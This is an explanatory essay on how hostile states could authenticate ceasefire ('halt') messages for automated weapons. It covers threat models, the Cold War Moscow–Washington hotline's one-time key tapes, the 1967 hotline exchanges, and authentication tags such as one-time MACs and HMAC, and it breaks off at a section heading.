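# Authenticating halt messages between military adversaries: cryptography and key management

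## What a halt message between enemies must prove

A state sends an enemy a halt message to request or agree that automated forces stop firing within a stated area for a stated time. The two states do not trust each other, and the message may arrive during a battle, so the receiver needs a way to tell a genuine message from a forgery. Cryptography offers several ways, all of which depend on keys that the enemies must exchange, guard and occasionally replace.

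Suppose States A and B are at war, and both have put drones, guns and missile batteries under software that finds targets and fires faster than a person could. A message reaches B's command post over a line that A's headquarters has used before: "hold automated fire in sector 4 for 20 minutes". B has seconds to decide whether to obey. If B ignores a genuine message, it will keep firing at forces that have stopped, but obeying a forged one could let an attacker move through sector 4 without facing automated fire.

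### Why automated forces might need a pause

In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton argue for such a pause by comparison with stock exchanges. On 6 May 2010 a large sale of futures contracts set off a cascade among high-speed trading programs, and about $1 trillion of market value vanished within minutes. Selling into a falling market made sense for each program but was ruinous for them collectively. Exchanges already had circuit breakers, rules that stop all trading when an index moves too fast, and after the crash they added breakers for single stocks. Brown, Gould and Hamilton fear a similar cascade between opposing military systems that respond to each other in fractions of a second. They doubt that human supervision alone would prevent it, since a commander with minutes to decide will tend to accept whatever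 the machine recommends.

They acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. An exchange trips the breaker whether or not traders want it to, and a battlefield has no exchange. They propose a treaty that would build a breaker into every autonomous weapon. It would trip on an agreed "escalation metric", based on such things as the number of combatants and the spread of the fronts, while reconnaissance kept running so that commanders could still see. They concede that an aggressor might keep its operations just below the threshold. Two enemies would also have to measure the same battle and arrive at the same number, which seems difficult.

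A halt message requires only that one side request a pause and the other decide whether to believe the request. But B then has no exchange to confirm the order to stop, so its assurance has to come from the message itself.

### What State B must know

Before its guns stop, B needs to be satisfied on five points.

- Origin: the message came from State A, and not from somebody who has got onto the line.
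- Integrity: nobody altered it on the way. Changing one character turns sector 4 into sector 1, or 20 minutes into 90.
- Freshness: A sent it now. A halt that A really did send last Tuesday is still, character for character, a genuine message, and anyone who recorded it can send it again today.
- Authority: the office behind the message had the power to stop A's forces. A brigade commander can answer for a brigade. During a coup, two people may each control some of A's transmitters and each claim to be the government.
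- Scope: A and B mean the same thing. B must know where sector 4 ends on A's map, whose clock runs the 20 minutes, whether "automated fire" takes in air defence, and what happens to a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) already in the air.

Cryptography handles origin and integrity well, and also freshness once the two sides add clocks or counters. The two states must agree on authority and scope beforehand, because cryptography cannot settle these for them. They can tie such an agreement to a key, for instance by deciding that B will accept a halt for the whole front only if it is authenticated with one particular key of A's.

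Authentication means checking who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Encryption hides a message's contents but does not necessarily authenticate it. Some ciphers scramble a message by combining each character with a character of secret material. An attacker who guesses where the "20" is can change the scrambled text so that B unscrambles it as "90", without learning the secret. Whether to hide a halt message is a separate choice, because an authenticated message can also be public. A might broadcast it unencrypted so that neutral governments can see it, or might hide it because a third party who learns that sector 4 will be quiet for 20 minutes could exploit that.

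Authentication also cannot establish A's intentions, because A may send a genuine halt message in order to reload. B has to check A's compliance separately, using radar, drones and people at the front to see whether A's guns have stopped.

### Keys, hashes, tags and signatures

Every method B can use to check a halt message depends on somebody keeping a key secret. A key is a random number, or a value made from one, that is too long for anybody to find by trying every possibility.

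A hash is a short, fixed-length value that anyone can compute from a message by a public procedure. Changing one character of the message produces a completely different hash, and if the procedure is sound, nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same hash. The hash can therefore identify a message, but B can't tell from the hash alone who sent it, because anyone who forges a halt message can compute its hash and send both.

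An authentication tag closes that gap with a secret key that both sides share. A's equipment computes the tag from the message and the key and sends it with the message. B's equipment computes a tag from the message it received and its own copy of the key, then compares the two tags. If an attacker has changed sector 4 to sector 1, the tags differ and B discards the message. However, B could have made the tag itself. B knows that it did not, but a neutral government looking at the tag a week later cannot tell.

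A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signing key stays secret in A and makes signatures. The verifying key can only check them, so A can hand it to B, give it to neutral states or print it in a newspaper. (The equipment normally works on the message's hash, which is shorter.) B and any outsider can then establish that A's signing key made the signature. B could not have made it without that key. B must still be certain that the verifying key belongs to A. If B accepts the key because A's ambassador delivered it by hand, that key is a trust anchor, a starting point from which B can come to trust A's other keys.

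A valid tag or signature shows only that someone used a particular key. B can infer that the message came from State A only while A's lawful authority controls that key. Once an unauthorized person knows the key or can use it, the key is compromised, and that person's halt message will pass B's check as easily as A's.

### Who might forge a halt

The easiest forger to stop is an outsider on the line. Security engineers usually assume that the outsider controls the line completely and can record, delay, alter and insert messages. Tags and signatures defeat the outsider's forgeries because the outsider lacks the keys. They can't stop the outsider from blocking messages, for example by cutting the cable, so B can still miss a halt.

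A third state that wants the war to continue has the same powers, plus an intelligence service and perhaps years to prepare. It may own a stretch of the cable or have agents close to the keys. It gains little from twenty quiet minutes in sector 4. It gains more by suppressing a genuine halt, or by forging one and making sure B's guns are attacked while they are silent. After such an attack, B is unlikely to believe A's next halt.

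State A can send genuine halts whenever it likes, but it might also forge an order to B's batteries that seems to come from B's own command. A can also send a halt and later deny having sent it. B can invent a halt from A, show it to neutral governments and accuse A of firing during the pause it declared. Outsiders cannot settle that dispute if the two sides rely on a shared secret key, but B cannot fabricate the evidence if A signs its halts.

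Insiders are the hardest to deal with because they already have the access that other attackers are trying to get. An officer in A who can reach the signing equipment may send a halt without permission, for money or out of conviction, and B will receive a technically valid message. An insider in B does not need A's key. Suppose B's national command post acts as a gateway, checking A's messages and reissuing them to B's forces under B's keys. A disloyal operator there can send those forces a halt that never arrived from A, or withhold one that did.

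### False halts and missed halts

B can make two errors. A false halt occurs when B's forces stop because of a halt message that A's authority did not send. A missed halt occurs when they fail to stop even though A's authority sent one. Precautions against either error tend to make the other more likely.

Suppose A sends every halt over two lines, a cable and a satellite link, and the fighting has left each with a one-in-ten chance of being down at any moment. Suppose also that an attacker has a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting a forgery through on each line. B can set its rule in two ways:

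| B's rule | Genuine halts missed | Forgeries that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on a message from either line | 1 in 100 | about 2 in 100 |
| Stop only if both lines carry it | 19 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

Under the stricter rule, B accepts almost no forged halts but misses almost a fifth of A's genuine ones, because a single dead line is enough to make B miss a halt. The figures are invented, and they make both rules look better than they are because they treat the lines as independent. A jammer or spy who can defeat the cable will often be able to defeat the satellite link too.

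Calling A's headquarters back to verify a halt message would expose many forgeries, but a five-minute call would use up a quarter of a 20-minute halt while the guns kept firing.

Good cryptography eases the trade-off between accepting forged halts and rejecting genuine ones, but doesn't remove it. Genuine halts are likely to be rare, while attempted forgeries may be constant. If A sends one real halt in a year and attackers send a thousand fakes, a duty officer who believes one fake in a hundred will cease fire about ten times because of forgeries and at most once because of A. A forger who has to guess a modern authentication tag has a negligible chance of success, even with a thousand attempts. But authentication can also make B's equipment reject a message that A truly sent, because an operator loaded last month's key, a clock drifted, or a shell destroyed the only device that can sign.

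Whether it is worse to miss a genuine halt message or obey a false one depends on the conflict. If two automated patrols started shooting by accident, a missed halt may turn the incident into a war. If A is massing for an offensive, obeying a false halt could lose B the whole sector. B has to choose its rule for accepting halt messages before it knows which situation it faces.

### How such messages pass today

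Enemies still send halt messages mainly from person to person. On 10 May 2025, after four days of missile and drone strikes between India and Pakistan, Pakistan's director general of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart at 15:35 Indian time. They agreed to stop all firing on land, in the air and at sea from 17:00, and to talk again on 12 May. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced the terms that evening.

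The call met State B's needs fairly well. The two offices had an established line, which was better evidence of origin than a voice alone. Because the conversation was live, it could not be a replay of an old message, and either general could ask what the other meant. The generals' authority came from their posts and the governments behind them. The 85 minutes before the deadline gave each headquarters time to send orders down the chain of command. Within hours each government was accusing the other of violations, but neither suggested that the call had been fake. The method's weakness for State B is that it is slow, since 85 minutes is more than four times the length of the pause that A wants in sector 4.

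A voice on an unexpected line is weak evidence of who is calling. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that during the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war, and that Pakistan put its air force on alert. Software can now imitate a voice from a short recording. Written links avoid voice impersonation, and Washington and Moscow chose text for their 1963 hotline.

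China and the United States have the newest arrangement between rivals. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that US officials proposed a dialogue to Vice Premier He Lifeng through which the two countries would notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. They did so shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington of 23 to 25 September 2026, and both governments published summaries as the visit ended. In the passage Lonergan quotes, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and an SI dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. SI, or "super intelligence", is the administration's preferred term for AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*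 (2026) listed the same two items but used the term AI. After its eight numbered points, it added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

The channel for AI incidents and the memorandum for the armed forces are separate undertakings. A request to hold automated fire in sector 4 relates to both, and neither summary makes clear where it would go.

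*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) describes the one-page Chinese statement as "light on details". *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by 17 November public materials still did not establish who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical event for an attack. The published wording also gives no method for telling a genuine alert from a false one. Lonergan points out that the arrangement has no enforcement or verification mechanism, and prefers to judge it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less opaque to each other. Diplomats can work with one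 text about "SI incidents" and another about "AI incidents", but equipment that has to act on a message in seconds would need a single agreed term.

Little new information became public in November. The two militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. In Xinhua's *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026), Chinese defence ministry spokesman Chen Xi said the two sides had exchanged views on avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation, but he did not mention the memorandum. A Russian news item, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreement inside the US administration was slowing talks on the memorandum. Ahead of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still spoke of a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents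 as something yet to be set up, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

At Shenzhen on 19 November, President Donald Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced one new result, that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), did not mention the incident channel. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). As Bessent described it, the pledge is mostly about starting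 operations: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He did not address whether a weapon may stop by itself when a valid message arrives from the enemy.

None of these arrangements includes a halt message that a machine could read and check on its own. No pair of adversaries appears to have announced one, though states might have reasons to keep such a system secret. People outside government are also working to improve crisis links. The Institute for Security and Technology, the American non-profit that published *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), has a project called CATALINK to build a resilient global communications system to prevent conflict or keep it from escalating.

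## The Moscow–Washington hotline and its exchanged key tapes

For about 25 years of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other secret keys to protect the hotline, a text link between their capitals. They had seen the need for such a link during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word settlement offer from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. A tougher message from Moscow arrived before the White House had finished its reply.

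On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed an agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America* (1963). It set up the link and specified how to key it. Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* dates the opening to 13 July. According to the weblog article *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), the American teleprinters (typewriters that send and print text over a wire) only left for Moscow on that day, and the first test messages followed on 30 August. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, so each government supplied four sets of machines in its own alphabet for the other's terminal.

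### A machine both sides could accept

Each teleprinter was connected to a cipher machine called the ETCRRM (Electronic Teleprinter Cryptographic Regenerative Repeater Mixer). The machine mixed each character of the message with the next character on a key tape, a paper tape punched with random characters. The receiver's machine reversed the process with a duplicate tape. Under the memorandum, the United States supplied the Soviet side with four sets of encoding equipment, and Moscow paid for them. The memorandum provides for an exchange of teleprinters only, although the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* describes the two sides as exchanging encoding devices.

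The ETCRRM's maker, Standard Telefon og Kabelfabrik in Oslo, was hardly neutral, though Crypto Museum reports that it had a reputation for being neutral and impartial. The firm was a subsidiary of the American company ITT, and Norway belonged to NATO. Crypto Museum's *ETCRRM* records that the firm had developed the machine for the Norwegian forces and NATO. NATO had approved the machine for its most secret traffic in 1954.

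Moscow could accept the machine anyway because it contained no secret. Anyone could buy one for about $1,000, and neither government had to show the other a cipher of its own. In *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, David Boak (1973) told new employees of the National Security Agency (NSA) that security lies in the keys, so an enemy who captures a machine without its keys still cannot read the traffic. He also warned that the switches and relays in cipher machines, including one-time-tape machines, give off faint radio signals that can reveal the text. An enemy who can study a machine in a laboratory can learn which signals to listen for, as each side of the hotline could with the other's model.

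Each government made the tapes for the messages it sent and gave the receiver a duplicate. The NSA made the American tapes, and Crypto Museum reports that the Soviets insisted on making their own. Each side could therefore rely on its own randomness to keep its messages secret from outsiders. If the NSA had made all the tapes, a flaw in its random process or a spy in its tape factory could have exposed Soviet messages to a third country, and Moscow would have had no way to check. Each side still had to trust the other to guard the duplicates.

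Accounts differ on how the tapes travelled. Crypto Museum and *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* both describe couriers taking American tapes to the American embassy in Moscow, which delivered them to the Soviet terminal, while Soviet tapes made the reverse journey. Under the memorandum, however, tapes for the Moscow terminal were to go through the Soviet embassy in Washington, and tapes for the Washington terminal through the American embassy in Moscow. Read literally, this means each side collected its tapes in the other's capital and carried them home, though practice may have differed. By either route, the tapes passed directly from one government to the other, and the receiver could accept them as genuine because it knew who had handed them over.

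### How a one-time tape hides a message

The machine represents each character as a group of bits (ones and zeros) and combines the message with the key by an operation called exclusive or, written XOR or ⊕. Where two bits are the same the result is 0, and where they differ it is 1. The readable message is the plaintext and the scrambled result is the ciphertext, so

ciphertext = plaintext ⊕ key.

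The receiver recovers the plaintext by computing ciphertext ⊕ key. Applying the same key a second time cancels it, because any bit XORed with itself gives 0.

Suppose State A enciphers the digit 6, which computers usually store as 00110110, with the key character 10100101. The ciphertext is 10010011. An eavesdropper who intercepts it can try every possible key. The key 10100101 turns the ciphertext into a 6, 10101011 turns it into an 8, and every other character also has exactly one key that produces it. If the tape is truly random, all these keys are equally likely, so trying them all does not reveal which character State A sent.

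The same reasoning applies to a whole message of n bits. Exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible keys turns a given plaintext into a given ciphertext, so the probability of seeing that ciphertext is 1/2ⁿ whatever the plaintext was. Seeing the ciphertext therefore cannot make any plaintext more or less likely. Cryptographers call this perfect secrecy, and no amount of computing power overcomes it. It does not conceal the length of a message or the fact that A sent one, although some machines transmitted continuously to hide from eavesdroppers when real traffic began.

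Perfect secrecy requires a random tape at least as long as the message. Both sides must keep the tape secret and never reuse it. Boak warned that security drops to "approximately 0" if an operator reuses a tape. An eavesdropper can then combine the two ciphertexts, which cancels the key and leaves the two plaintexts mixed only with each other. A correct guess at a word in one reveals the matching part of the other. Hotline operators destroyed each tape after use.

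The method uses a lot of tape. Boak described rolls of 100,000 characters that cost $4.55 each and lasted 166 minutes at 100 words a minute. At the hotline's 66 words a minute, such a roll would have lasted just over four hours. A halt message needs very little tape, since "HOLD UNTIL 0600" is 15 characters.

The two tapes also have to stay synchronized. Boak explained that on the simplest machines, a single character lost on the line left the receiver one position behind, and everything after it printed as gibberish until the operators stopped and started again. If that happened to a halt message, State B would know that A had sent something but not what, and could easily miss the halt.

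### Changing the hour without the key

The proof of secrecy does not cover an attacker who alters the ciphertext. Suppose A sends "HOLD UNTIL 0600" over a line the attacker controls, and the attacker already knows the text. Learning it may need little spying if A's halts always follow the same form and an informant has reported the hour. The attacker wants B to read 0800 instead.

In ASCII, the common computer code for letters and digits, 6 is 00110110 (0x36 in hexadecimal notation) and 8 is 00111000 (0x38). They differ in three bits, which the pattern 00001110 marks. The attacker flips those three bits of the ciphertext as it passes:

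| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| A's character, "6" | 00110110 |
| Character on A's key tape | 10100101 |
| Ciphertext that A sends | 10010011 |
| Bits that the attacker flips | 00001110 |
| Ciphertext that B receives | 10011101 |
| Same character on B's key tape | 10100101 |
| What B's machine prints, "8" | 00111000 |

B's guns now stay silent for two hours longer than A asked. The attacker did this without the key, because flipping a bit in the ciphertext flips the same bit in the plaintext whatever the key is. The attacker does need to know the original character. If the hour had been 0500, the same three flips would have turned the 5 into a semicolon, and B's operator would probably have asked for the message again. The hotline's teleprinters used an older five-bit code, but the attack works the same way on it.

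An attacker who knows a whole message can combine it with the ciphertext to recover that stretch of the key, then use the key to encipher any other text of the same length. The attacker has to substitute the new message in transit, since B's machine will use that stretch of tape only once. The hotline's test messages may have made this possible, because the operators had a stock of texts and repeated many of them many times, according to the Associated Press' *Hot Line* (1985). Someone who controlled the circuits and knew which text was due could in principle have replaced the golf rules with a message to the Kremlin. There is no public evidence that anybody tried.

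An authentication tag on each message would expose both kinds of tampering, but none of the published hotline agreements requires one.

### What vouched for the sender

The messages carried no authentication tag, so the two governments had to rely on other evidence, beginning with the key tape itself. If someone without the tape transmitted at random, the Pentagon's printer would produce nonsense, so a page of readable Russian was good evidence that somebody with the Soviet tape had composed it. It was weaker evidence that a number on the page was correct, since one digit looks as plausible as another. It also couldn't prove to a third party that Moscow had sent the message, because Washington held duplicates of the Soviet tapes and could have enciphered a forgery itself.

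The circuits gave some further protection. The original cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a back-up radio link through Tangier. The known interruptions were all accidents. The National Security Agency's *Cryptolog* (1983) lists a manhole fire in Baltimore, a Finnish farmer's tractor, a fishing trawler and a bulldozer in Copenhagen. Two satellite circuits became the main route in 1978, which ended the dependence on other countries' equipment, and the cable became a back-up. Technicians at the American ground station saw only scrambled signals, because the deciphering machines were at the terminals. A disloyal technician could not have read a message, but one who already knew its text could have altered it by flipping bits. By 1983, however, each message went out over all three circuits at once, so anyone who compared the copies would have noticed an alteration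 on one circuit.

The Associated Press reported that when a presidential message arrived at the Pentagon for transmission, the officer in charge locked the door and telephoned the White House to validate it. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 186* (1985) required the president or a presidential designee to authorize every release, and imposed a two-man rule at each terminal. It also created a committee to review procedures for "authentication and release" of messages. Those procedures may have included code words or other checks that remain secret.

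Such precautions made it harder for an American officer to send an unauthorized message, but the Soviets could not check whether the Americans followed them. The Americans knew even less about the Soviet end. Western accounts still disagree on whether the Soviet terminal was in the Kremlin or in the Communist Party's headquarters across Red Square.

Washington tested the line every even hour and Moscow every odd hour, around the clock. The test messages covered subjects ranging from the rules of American football to Russian hairstyles of the 17th century, and deliberately avoided politics. A message that printed properly showed that the circuits worked and that the tapes at both ends matched. If a thief had replaced a tape or an operator had loaded the wrong one, the other side would have noticed within about two hours, but the tests could not have revealed that a tape had been copied.

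### The messages of June 1967

The only hotline messages that scholars can readily consult are those from the Six-Day War. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) counts 19 messages between President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, from 5 to 10 June 1967, plus one retransmitted telegram. Kosygin's opening message reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. on 5 June. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on that morning calls it the first substantive message on the line, although other accounts say that Washington had used the link the day President John F. Kennedy was assassinated.

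The Soviets first wanted to know whether Johnson was in the room. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was in Washington during the war and later went through the texts with Nathaniel Davis of the National Security Council staff. According to Davis's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Thompson recalled that Moscow asked more than once when the president would be there. The tape could show the Soviets that they were connected to the American terminal, but not who was beside it. Any answer came over the same line from the same operators, so the Soviets had to trust them.

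Style was an unreliable check of authenticity. The American operators had asked their Moscow counterparts how to address Kosygin, were told "Comrade Kosygin", and used that in Johnson's first message. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, was at the Moscow end and told Thompson that he had been startled. The Russians wondered whether the president was making fun of them, until Dobrynin guessed what had happened. The message was genuine, but a receiver who judged by style alone would have had good reason to suspect a forgery. However, a reply of the same day, published as *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, begins "Dear Mr. Kosygin". Thompson may have had another message in mind, or the file copy may differ from what the operators typed.

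The Soviet letters had little personal style. They averaged 99 words in Russian, while the American letters averaged 167 in English, and Simon and Simon think the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, probably drafted most or all of them collectively. A familiar tone could suggest that a letter came from the Soviet leadership, but it would be weak evidence that the letter came from Kosygin himself, and a three-word halt message is too short to have a tone.

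The gravest exchange came on 10 June, when Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union would act, "including military" action, unless Israel stopped its operations within hours. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that those two words were there, which guarded against mistranslation but not forgery. Officials in the White House Situation Room focused on what Moscow intended and whether Israeli forces were still advancing in Syria. CIA director Richard Helms tried to find out about the advance through friendly governments that still had diplomats in Damascus. Tension eased after televised proceedings at the United Nations, a source independent of the hotline, showed Washington that Israel regarded the ceasefire as in effect.

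Davis's memorandum doesn't mention either side doubting where the messages came from. But nobody is known to have attempted a forgery, so although the crisis shows how leaders used an authenticated link, it doesn't show how well the link would have resisted an attack.

June 1967 also showed that two officials can speak for the same government through proper channels and take different positions. On the morning of 6 June, Johnson proposed that both countries support a ceasefire together with a prompt withdrawal of forces. Kosygin did not answer for more than eight hours. Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, Nikolai Fedorenko, agreed in New York to a ceasefire without withdrawal, which according to Thompson was no longer what Kosygin wanted. Washington took Fedorenko's version, which it preferred, and used the hotline that evening to hold Moscow to it. If A's generals and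 diplomats sent different terms for a halt, B would also have to choose between them, while fighting continued.

Although the link was fast, people took time to handle the messages. Notations on Johnson's letter from that evening, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967), show that he approved it at 7:45 p.m. and that the operators transmitted it 38 minutes later. On 8 June the hotline worked more as its founders had intended. After an attack on the American ship Liberty, Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were on their way there. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee the next day that Washington had at first suspected Egypt, and had used the line again to tell Moscow that the attackers were Israeli.

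### From paper tape to e-mail

The two governments changed the equipment several times but kept the one-time key for decades. The *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the Soviet Union, which covered the move to satellite circuits in 1971, expressly required one-time-tape encoding. It let Washington choose the encoding machine and left the 1963 rule on tapes in force. Because each side could now have several terminals, it also made each responsible for copying the tapes for its own sites, which created more copies that could be stolen.

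In 1980 the Siemens M-190, a West German machine, replaced the ETCRRM. It worked on the same principle and was compatible with the older machines, so the tape exchange could continue unchanged. The Pentagon had installed its units by 1976 and tested them for several years before relying on them. According to the Associated Press, the two sides bought a foreign machine because neither wanted to offer its own and risk revealing too much about its technology.

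In July 1984 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add fax to the hotline. Under the U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America* (1984), microprocessors would combine the digital fax signal with random data read from floppy disks, the same method as the one-time tape but with the key stored on disk. Crypto Museum reports that IBM personal computers did the encryption, while *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* leaves open whether it was done by those computers or separate ones. If each disk held 360 kilobytes, then usual on an IBM PC, it would have lasted about ten minutes at the agreed speed of 4,800 bits per second.

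Unlike the 1963 arrangement, the fax agreement called for the United States to supply the keys for both directions until the Soviet side could make its own disks, after which each side would again supply the other. The agreement set no date for the change. Until then, Moscow depended on American-made keys to keep its own faxes secret from third countries.

Fax also made letters somewhat harder to alter. To change a digit on a scanned page, an attacker would have to know almost exactly how the machine had encoded that part of the image, which is much harder than knowing that a typed message says 0600. Handwriting could also serve as evidence of authorship. In 1986 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev sent President Ronald Reagan a 13-page handwritten letter over the link. The fax ran alongside the teleprinters from 1985 until 1988, when the operators shut the teleprinters down.

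A second link opened on 1 April 1988, between new Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the two capitals. The hotline is reserved for heads of government, whereas the centres exchange the notifications that arms control agreements require. According to Crypto Museum, their link went through the same upgrades as the hotline, but faster, moving from teleprinters with one-time tape to fax with one-time keys on personal computers, and then in late 1995 to secure e-mail with a chat channel for the operators. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined the link. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres to pass on warnings about cyber incidents that one side might mistake for an attack by the other.

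The hotline moved to e-mail on 1 January 2008. It uses commercial software over two satellite links and a fibre-optic cable, and the operators coordinate by chat. The published accounts do not explain how the two governments now generate or exchange keys, or whether the e-mails carry authentication tags or digital signatures. In 2018 the Russian embassy in Washington said that American specialists had tested a scrambler made by the Russian state company Avtomatika and recommended it for the presidents' separate telephone link. If so, the Americans had agreed to rely on an adversary's cipher equipment after inspecting it. In 1963 neither side had been willing to offer the other its cipher equipment.

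## Shared secret keys

The hotline's one-time tapes hid each message, but they could not stop an attacker who knew the text from changing 0600 to 0800. An authentication tag, which both sides compute from the message and a shared secret key, can prevent this. The simplest kind of tag needs only school arithmetic and, like the one-time tape, stays secure no matter how much computing power the attacker has.

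### A tag for one message

A and B agree on a prime number p, which may be public, and on two secret numbers a and b, each drawn at random from 0 to p − 1. A writes its message as a number m smaller than p and computes

tag = a·m + b mod p,

where "mod p" means dividing by p and keeping the remainder. A and B use a and b for one message only, then destroy them.

If p = 101, a = 37 and b = 58, and 12 is the agreed code for "hold automated fire in sector 4 for 20 minutes", A computes 37 × 12 + 58 = 502. The remainder after dividing by 101 is 98, so A sends the message 12 with the tag 98. B does the same calculation, also gets 98, and accepts the message.

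Now suppose an attacker intercepts the pair and wants B to receive 13, the code for a halt of 90 minutes. The attacker knows that 12a + b leaves a remainder of 98. That rules out most keys, but for every possible a there is still exactly one b that fits:

| If a is | b must be | and the tag for 13 is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 98 |
| 1 | 86 | 99 |
| 2 | 74 | 100 |
| 3 | 62 | 0 |
| 37 (the true key) | 58 | 34 |

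The full table has 101 equally likely rows, each giving a different tag for 13. Any tag the attacker picks therefore has a 1 in 101 chance of being right, the same as if the attacker had never seen A's message.

The same holds for any other message m′, whose tag is 98 + a(m′ − 12) mod 101. Because 101 is prime, multiplying the 101 possible values of a by the difference between the two messages gives 101 different remainders. A modulus of 100 would be much weaker, because an attacker could change 12 to 62, which changes the tag by 50a. Modulo 100, that change is 0 if a is even and 50 if a is odd, so the attacker could guess one of the two and succeed half the time.

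A must not reuse the key, because two messages with their tags reveal it. The formula describes a line with slope a that meets the vertical axis at b, and each message with its tag is a point on that line. An attacker with one point cannot tell which of the many lines through it is the right one, but a second point determines the line. If A uses the same key to send message 20, the tag is 91. The attacker subtracts one equation from the other to get 8a = −7 mod 101, whose only solution is a = 37, and then finds b = 58. With both values, the attacker can tag any message as A would.

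A real system would use a p near 2¹²⁸, which would cut a forger's chance to about one in 3.4 × 10³⁸. "HOLD UNTIL 0600" takes 120 bits, so it fits in a single m. The two secret numbers take 32 bytes together, so a one-megabyte file holds enough for more than 31,000 halts. A can number the pairs and send each pair's number openly with its message, so that a lost message doesn't put the two sides out of step the way a lost character did on the hotline.

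In *Codes Which Detect Deception* (1974), Edgar Gilbert, Jessie MacWilliams and Neil Sloane proved that if such a scheme has K possible keys, a forger using the best strategy can succeed with a probability of at least 1/√K. Simmons credits them with this bound in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* and places it in his general theory of authentication. The example has 101 × 101 = 10,201 keys, whose square root is 101, so no other scheme with as many keys could do better. To hold a forger to one chance in N, A and B need N² possible keys, which takes twice as many secret digits as the tag has.

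Mark Wegman and Lawrence Carter reduced the amount of key needed in 1981. They showed that A and B can keep the same a for many messages if they change b every time, because a fresh b conceals a·m just as a one-time tape conceals a letter. They also showed how to tag long messages without a correspondingly long key.

### Tags that rest on hard computation

Most tags in use today have no such proof. HMAC, which Mihir Bellare, Ran Canetti and Hugo Krawczyk published in 1996, makes a tag by hashing the key with the message and then hashing the result with the key again:

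HMAC = H(K₂, H(K₁, m)),

where H is the hash, and K₁ and K₂ are two variants of one secret key. The second hash is there for a reason. With several common hash functions, someone who has seen a single hash of the key and message can work out the hash of a longer message that begins the same way. An attacker could then add words to the end of A's halt without knowing the key.

One 256-bit HMAC key can authenticate a vast number of messages, so A and B do not need to keep exchanging key material. But in principle, the messages and tags already sent contain enough information to find the key. A and B therefore have to assume that finding it, or forging a tag without it, would take too much computation.

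Simmons illustrates the difference with DES, the American encryption standard of the time, which had 56-bit keys. The 1974 bound implies that an ideal attacker could deceive the receiver at least four times in a billion. But in his example a real attacker who guessed had about one chance in 10¹⁹, because nobody could do the search needed to exploit an intercepted message. That protection was gone by 1998, eleven years after Simmons presented his paper, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

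However, this matters less for authenticating a halt than for keeping a secret, because a computational tag has to resist forgery only while its key is in use. An enemy can record encrypted letters and read them decades later, when computers have improved, but a forger who breaks a tag key after A and B have retired it gains nothing. A 256-bit key is also much harder to find than a 56-bit one, since even the best known search on a quantum computer would take around 2¹²⁸ steps.

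Both kinds of tag suit messages between enemies because they are quick to compute and send. An ordinary processor computes one in microseconds. A 128-bit tag takes less than two seconds to send at 75 bits a second, a rate to which military short-wave radios fall back when conditions are poor. At that rate, a common elliptic-curve signature takes about seven seconds, and the smallest version of ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers, takes more than four minutes.

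Shared keys also mean that A and B don't have to rely on the mathematics behind public-key signatures. Each may suspect that the other's mathematicians have secretly found a short cut for forging signatures, and neither can prove otherwise. One-time tags provably have no such short cut, but the proof covers only the arithmetic. An attacker could still forge tags by exploiting a predictable random-number generator or bribing a clerk.

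### State B can forge State A's halt

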